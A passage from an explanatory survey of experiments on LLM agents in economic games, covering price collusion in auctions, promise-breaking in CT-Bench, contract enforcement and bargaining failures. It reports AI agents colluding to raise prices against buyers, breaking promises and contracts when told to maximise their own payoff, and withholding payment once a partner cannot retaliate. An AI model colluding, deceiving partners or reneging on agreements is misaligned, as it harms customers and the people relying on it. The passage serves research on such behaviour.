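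In the three-player public goods game from the start of this account, a contributor who stops giving to protest against a free-rider takes as many points from the other contributor as from the free-rider. Each player has 1 point, and the pot grows by half. If two contribute and one does not, the free-rider ends with 2 points and the contributors with 1 each. If one contributor then stops giving, the free-rider drops to 1.5 points and the remaining contributor to 0.5, so each loses half a point.

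A trader can stop supplying the cheat without harming its honest partners, and it can still believe what those partners say.

Comparing the two games does not cleanly test this explanation, because the orchard also had four players instead of two, different payoffs, and public messages instead of private ones. The researchers suggest that public messages made matters worse because no single agent had a strong enough reason to call out the cheat. They could isolate the effect of refusal by letting agents in the same orchard either vote to stop one of them from harvesting or decline to share with it.

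Traders in Ng and Shen's marketplace could reject any offer, as in the two-player game. That should limit what a liar can take from any one victim. But a liar can still turn honest traders against each other, as the saboteurs did with their insinuations.

### Sellers who agree on a price

Competing sellers also face a social dilemma, because each can gain by undercutting the rest. Talk that helps them keep prices high is collusion, and it makes their customers pay more.

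*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In half of the sessions, the sellers could message one another, but the prompt did not suggest how to use the messages.

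Sellers that could talk asked for prices above $90, and their prices became more alike over time. The average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. But sellers with messages earned $451 in total per session, compared with $613 without. Dividing these totals by the average profit per sale suggests that talking sellers made about 43 sales and silent ones about 79. The talking sellers had agreed on prices that many buyers would not pay. The totals varied widely between sessions, so the loss could be partly chance, but talking clearly did not bring the sellers an easy gain.

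The LessWrong post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* prints many of the agents' messages from a similar auction with three sellers and three buyers. Agents running on models from every major developer proposed minimum prices. Some arranged to take turns. A Grok 4 agent, for example, wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". Another model, o3, rated each game for illegal conduct, and between 19 and 75 percent of games scored at least 7 out of 10, depending on the agents' model. Every game included some messaging, so the post cannot show how much the messages raised prices.

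None of the quoted messages contains a threat to punish a seller that undercuts. Agents appealed to shared profits, asked for confirmation and urged one another to "stay firm". A Claude Sonnet 4 agent complained that one seller's aggressive pricing was hurting everybody, but proposed only a higher minimum price. The post describes the agents as enforcing their price floors, but the messages it quotes show persuasion. It quotes only some of the messages, so others may have contained threats.

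A cartel can work without spoken threats because its members may expect a price war anyway, so what matters is whether they would actually start one. Tran and Yu (2026) tested this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the rival's next price in the two versions. Even a rival that cared only about its current profit would lower its price by 29 to 44 percent of the cut, so they looked for a stronger response.

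Of nine LLM pricing agents with no training for the task and no instruction to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished a competitor's price cut, which it matched in full. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars in their private notes never started one. Many kept prices high because they followed a fixed rule or misjudged the market, and a competitor could have undercut them without provoking a response.

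These agents could not message each other, so the experiment does not show whether talk would have made them more willing to punish cheating. It does show that high prices and fierce words are poor evidence that a cartel can withstand cheating. If the sellers in the auctions were equally unlikely to retaliate, their agreements would have protected them only until one of them undercut the others.

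Agents can also raise prices without talking. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents did so without any explicit agreement, while short-sighted ones lowered prices, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Communication seems to help people collude more than the theory predicts. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment by Fonseca and Normann in which people used communication to keep colluding even where reasoning back from the last round ruled it out.

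### How people compare

The evidence that talk helps people cooperate is older and much larger. David Sally's 1995 review of experiments from 1958 to 1992 and Daniel Balliet's 2010 review both found that conversation raises cooperation in social dilemmas, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues note. In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found that groups sharing a resource earned more in total when they talked face to face, even when nobody could enforce their agreements.

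People respond in much the same way when they talk with machines. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran an experiment with 234 people, most of whom played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Participants cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not chat with the AI and in 84 percent when they could chat once before the first round. Chatting before every round raised cooperation only slightly further, to 85 percent.

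Each player earned 30 points for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection, 37 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing for cooperating alone. With those payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.35, and the game's δ was well above that. A self-interested participant who thought the AI was at least 27 percent likely to play grim trigger should have preferred grim trigger to constant defection. Many people evidently had less confidence than that, or did not reason this way, until they had talked to the AI.

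Participants who played another person and could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who played the AI under the same rules, though the gap narrowed in later games. Psychologists have found that people are reluctant to cooperate with machines in one-shot games without communication, but talk seems to remove that reluctance.

One conversation was enough in this experiment, but not in the similar one by Dvorak and Fehrler on which Anwar and Georgalos based theirs. There, people played other people. Chatting before the game raised cooperation by 53 points, and chatting in every round raised it further. Anwar and Georgalos point out that their AI almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so players seldom had to restore cooperation. The earlier experiment also showed players the wrong move 10 percent of the time. As with the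 Gemma agents, more talk may have helped there because players had misunderstandings to sort out.

Human results may not carry over to self-interested LLM agents, because people tend to keep their word. According to earlier research that Anwar and Georgalos review, group discussion reduces defection largely because it leads people to make commitments and keep them. Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's own study kept almost all their promises to cooperate. Agents told to maximise their payoff go back on about half of their announcements, so their promises deserve less weight unless they would lose something by breaking them.

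People carried out their threats less reliably. Participants who had threatened to punish defection did so only about half the time when their partner defected. When participants could chat with the AI every round, their most common strategy was unconditional cooperation. It best described 40 percent of them, compared with 15 percent of those who chatted with another person. They lost little by trusting the AI because it seldom took advantage of them. An AI told to deceive them could have earned 37 points per round from anyone who kept cooperating, 7 more than by playing fair.

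## What does adding enforcement show about the cause?

If communication fails because traders can break promises without penalty, then enforcing those promises should restore trade. In theory it does, even between traders who will never meet again. In experiments, enforcement usually helps self-interested LLM agents but does not recover all the gains from trade, because agents may leave important terms out of a contract or fail to agree on a deal.

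### Binding the same promise

Suppose A and B each promise to deliver, and both sign a contract under which a trader that breaks its promise pays the other *f* points. A court can see who delivered and always collects. If both traders cheat, their payments cancel out. These are the payoffs when *f* is 2:

| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
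| **A cheats** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

As with the court fine described earlier, delivery is A's better choice whatever B does if *f* is above 1.

The victim receives the penalty, so the contract moves points between the traders without destroying any. At *f* = 3, a victim ends up with 2 points, the same as if its partner had delivered. The payment also gives victims a reason to report a breach, and Bob had no such reason when Ann shirked.

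A mediator achieves the same result without a penalty. Suppose each trader can sign up with a neutral party that collects and exchanges the goods only if both sign up. If only one does, that trader makes and delivers nothing.

| | B signs up | B delivers directly | B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs up** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A delivers directly** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

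Signing up never earns A less than cheating, and it earns 2 points instead of 0 if B signs up too. If B cheats, A earns 0 either way, so mutual cheating is still an equilibrium.

Neither calculation involves δ, so contracts and mediation can both work in a single trade. This fits the high scores Tewolde and colleagues found for contracts (0.80) and mediation (0.70).

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* reports a test of a similar penalty in a simulated shop where only sellers knew the quality of their goods. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In one version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. With these payoffs, honesty earns a seller more on average if the chance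 of a challenge is above 25 percent.

Both versions had public ratings, and the researchers ran each five times with GPT-4o agents. Adding deposits cut the average number of counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

In a separate set of runs where sellers could message one another, there were only 7 to 10 counterfeit sales, even without deposits. The researchers had used those messages to spread news of financial pressure, which they expected to encourage cheating. They did not test the message channel on its own, so it is unclear why sellers cheated so little.

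### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a game in which agents can make promises with or without a binding contract. Two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player scores only by reaching the goal, which earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left.

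In the main version, players could not swap chips directly. They could only promise to pay for some of each other's moves, and could later refuse to pay. Suppose each player needs two chips from the other. If both keep their promises, each spends six chips and finishes with 70 points. A player that accepts payment for two moves and then pays for none finishes with 80, while its partner gets stuck and scores nothing.

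Wyse and colleagues tested six models, pairing each with a copy of itself and telling each copy to maximise its own score. Neither player needed help on 20 of the 80 boards, both did on another 20, and only one did on the remaining 40.

They then added two kinds of contract that covered moves onto particular squares. In both, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate before anyone moved. For a code contract, another model turned their agreement into a list of squares and payers, which both players had to approve. Software then made the payments. For a natural-language contract, the model reread the negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. If it did, the payment went through.

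The table shows the share of promised payments that players failed to make when they had no contract, followed by their joint score under each condition. A score of 1 means both players reached the goal by the shortest route.

| Model | Payments not made | No contract | Code contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
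| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Code contracts raised the average score from 0.77 to 0.89, and nearly all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Broken promises only partly explain which models benefited. Qwen3-30B broke almost all its promises and gained the most, but Llama 4 Scout broke more than half and gained nothing.

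The code contracts did not make the agents much more honest. They still failed to make 29 percent of the payments they promised outside the contract, but they made 38 percent fewer such promises because the contract already covered some of the squares they needed.

In another version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot, so neither could take a chip and give nothing back. They averaged 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a code contract. That gain of 0.03 is much smaller than the 0.12 that code contracts added when players could break their promises, as one would expect if lack of commitment was part of the problem. However, on-the-spot swaps alone raised the average by only 0.04 over breakable promises, so some of the 0.12 probably came from having the players plan their routes together before they moved.

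Natural-language contracts did no better than having no contract, although their payments were as automatic as those under code contracts. The model that interpreted them approved only 3 of 1,155 moves by mistake. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a code contract and 46 percent with a natural-language contract.

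On those boards, both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed per game. The players had to arrange the rest themselves, and they agreed to half as many extra payments under natural-language contracts as under code contracts. When they refused a payment under a natural-language contract, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under code contracts. They seem to have concluded that they needed no more trades because they already had an agreement. Contracting can get in the way of trade in other settings too, as in Ng and Shen's marketplace, where it did worse than talk alone.

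Wyse and colleagues also tried a contract that still let players break promises but gave them a stake in each other's success. Each player could offer its partner up to 20 of its own points, to be transferred if the player making the offer reached the goal. A player due to receive 10 points would therefore gain by giving up one more 5-point chip if that got its partner to the goal. Yet the average score rose only to 0.78, and players still broke 30 percent of their promises.

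Each game was independent, so a player that broke a promise did not lose trades in later games. CT-Bench therefore shows what contracts add when agents have no continuing relationship. Contracts might add less between regular partners.

### The same agreement with and without enforcement

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. Pairs of agents played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each agent chose whether to cooperate and whether to put in high or low effort. A contract could depend on whether an agent cooperated but not on its effort.

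Some pairs of agents could not communicate. Others negotiated and approved a written contract, knowing that nothing would enforce it. A third group also negotiated and approved a contract, but knew that software would carry out its terms. The table shows how often both agents cooperated with high effort, the best outcome for the pair, averaged over five models.

| Instructions | No communication | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
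|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No instruction about whose payoff to favour | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Enforcing contracts made a large difference for agents told to be selfish. Without enforcement, only GPT-5.4 mini ever reached the best outcome. It did so in 52 percent of games, which accounts for the entire 10 percent figure for unenforced contracts. With enforcement, four of the five models reached the best outcome in 38 to 61 percent of games, while GPT-4o almost never did.

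Agents that weren't told whose payoff to favour did just as well without enforcement as with it. Agreeing on a plan was enough for them, even in a single game where each could gain by breaking it. Lack of commitment was therefore mainly a problem for agents that were told to put themselves first.

Newer models also break detailed contracts when they are told to maximise their own payoff. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out unenforced 11-week supply contracts. Each agent's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the agent broke it. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role.

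GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the customer, had the highest rate of breaking contracts. It typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, when the supplier could no longer retaliate. This earned it about 6 percent more than a customer program that honoured the contract. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make agents more reliable. Telling agents not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 3 and 13 percent, but the agents earned less.

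Enforcement can also hold agents to a bad agreement. Huang and colleagues ran a simulation in which agents fished from a shared lake and could always talk. When the fish regrew at a known rate, enforced contracts reduced the total catch by about 28 units compared with talk alone, while unenforced contracts raised it by about 32. The agents had set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain. When an enforced contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 percent of rounds.

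### When nobody can prove a breach

In the hidden-effort game, selfish agents with enforced contracts cooperated 82 percent of the time but reached the best outcome in only 39 percent of games. They often kept to the contract but held back effort, which the contract did not cover.

The trading example can show why a harsher penalty would not help. Suppose a trader gives up 1 point to make a good carefully, or half a point to make it carelessly. The other trader gains 3 points from a carefully made good and 1 point from a careless one. The court can tell whether a good arrived but not how carefully the trader made it.

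Each trader earns 2 points if both take care and half a point if both are careless. A contract with a penalty of 2 points for non-delivery makes even a careless delivery better than none. But a trader saves half a point by being careless, whatever the partner does, and the court treats careful and careless deliveries alike. Self-interested traders therefore exchange careless goods and earn 1 point between them, when they could have earned 4. Raising the penalty to 100 changes nothing, because neither trader ever incurs it.

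Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For each contract and each set of circumstances, they compare the highest possible total payoff with the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium. They assume that under every available contract, there is a nonzero chance of circumstances in which no equilibrium reaches the highest possible total. Agents cannot offset that shortfall in other circumstances, because they can never exceed the highest possible total, so every contract leaves an average loss.

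The proof also shows that the loss is at least the probability of the least likely circumstances multiplied by the smallest loss from missing the best outcome. The trading example has only one set of circumstances, so this minimum is 1.5 points, the loss when only one trader is careless. The actual loss is 3 points because both traders are careless.

The conclusion follows quickly from the assumption, so its importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues show that it holds if a court cannot distinguish the best behaviour from a profitable betrayal, or if the gain from betrayal exceeds any penalty the court can impose. It fails if a contract can cover everything that matters, or if penalties are unlimited and depend on the right outcome.

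Suppose an inspector catches a tenth of carelessly made goods and never condemns carefully made ones. A penalty above 5 points would then make care worthwhile, because the expected penalty would exceed the half point saved by carelessness. The loss would remain only if the traders could not pay such a penalty or the law did not allow it. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* accordingly limits the claim to losses that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate, or "no common mechanism" in the conference listing.

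Huang and colleagues also discuss an objection from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Maskin and Tirole argued that people who cannot describe future events may still be able to forecast how much each outcome would be worth to them, and could write a contract based on those values. Their argument assumes the parties can commit not to renegotiate, which other economists have disputed.

Repeated dealing can also deter carelessness that a contract cannot, because a buyer may notice poor workmanship that it cannot prove in court. Suppose both traders take care until one is careless, after which both are always careless. The first to be careless gains half a point now but loses 1.5 points in every later round, so taking care is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/4, which is lower than the 1/3 needed without a contract.

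LLM agents may leave out terms that a court could enforce. In experiments by Sajja and colleagues, none of the contracts that agents negotiated by default covered events such as ingredients spoiling. In one environment with very unpredictable supplies, only three of nine model pairings reached contracts that would benefit both sides on average. When the researchers prompted the agents to add clauses for such events, the agents did, but the contracts became barely more complete or likely to succeed.

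### Agents that value the other side's gains

Huang and colleagues conclude that rules are not enough and that developers should build agents that care about others. In their model, such an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff. In the trading example, taking care lowers a trader's own payoff by half a point but raises the total by 1.5, so the trader will take care if λ is above 1/3.

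Without a contract, delivering a careful good instead of nothing lowers the trader's own score by 1 point and raises the total by 2, so a trader does it only if λ is above 1/2. At λ = 0.4, concern for others alone leads to no trade, and a contract between selfish traders produces 1 of the 4 available points. Combining the contract with this level of concern produces all 4, because traders deliver to avoid the penalty and take care with the good because they value their partner's gain.

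In the experiment, agents told to maximise the group's payoff reached the best outcome almost every time, with or without a contract. This mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. Huang and colleagues estimated λ, the weight an agent puts on the group's payoff, from silent games without that instruction. It was close to zero for four of the five models and clearly positive only for GPT-4o.

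A considerate agent may also leave its user worse off. In the trading example, a careful agent with a careless partner earns nothing, while the partner earns 2.5 points. If the agent were careless too, it would earn half a point. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit considerate ones, and suggest that agents might inspect each other's code before agreeing to work together. Without some such check, an agent could claim to care about its partner whether or not it did.

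### Deals that fail before anyone can break them

Even perfect enforcement applies only to deals that agents reach. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in markets where software carried out every accepted trade. They told the agents to maximise their own gains and varied how much each agent knew about the others.

In one market, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price without talking. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

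Suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $80 to a buyer. Any price in between benefits both. But if the seller asks for $70 and the buyer bids $50, each hoping for a better deal, they don't trade and lose the $40 gain, even though neither has broken a promise.

Agents obtained a smaller share of the possible gains when they knew everyone's exact costs and values than when they knew only how these ranked. The share fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for Grok 4.7. The software still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less.

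Talking did not always prevent such losses. In another market, a buyer and a seller exchanged offers for a single item. GPT-5.1 agents that knew a profitable price existed still failed to agree in 30 percent of negotiations limited to four messages. When they also knew each other's exact figures, only about 7 percent failed, but the agreements became much more lopsided.

Agents also lost gains by replacing a good trade with a worse one during bargaining. When two agents negotiated swaps of two resources, exact information led several models to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 instead used the information to find better trades, and its share rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent.

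Longer conversations helped most when agents knew little about each other. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains by 31 percentage points when each agent knew only its own values, but by 3 points when both knew everything. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest total gain and let either agent refuse it. When the mediator had exact information, the agents obtained nearly all the possible gains.
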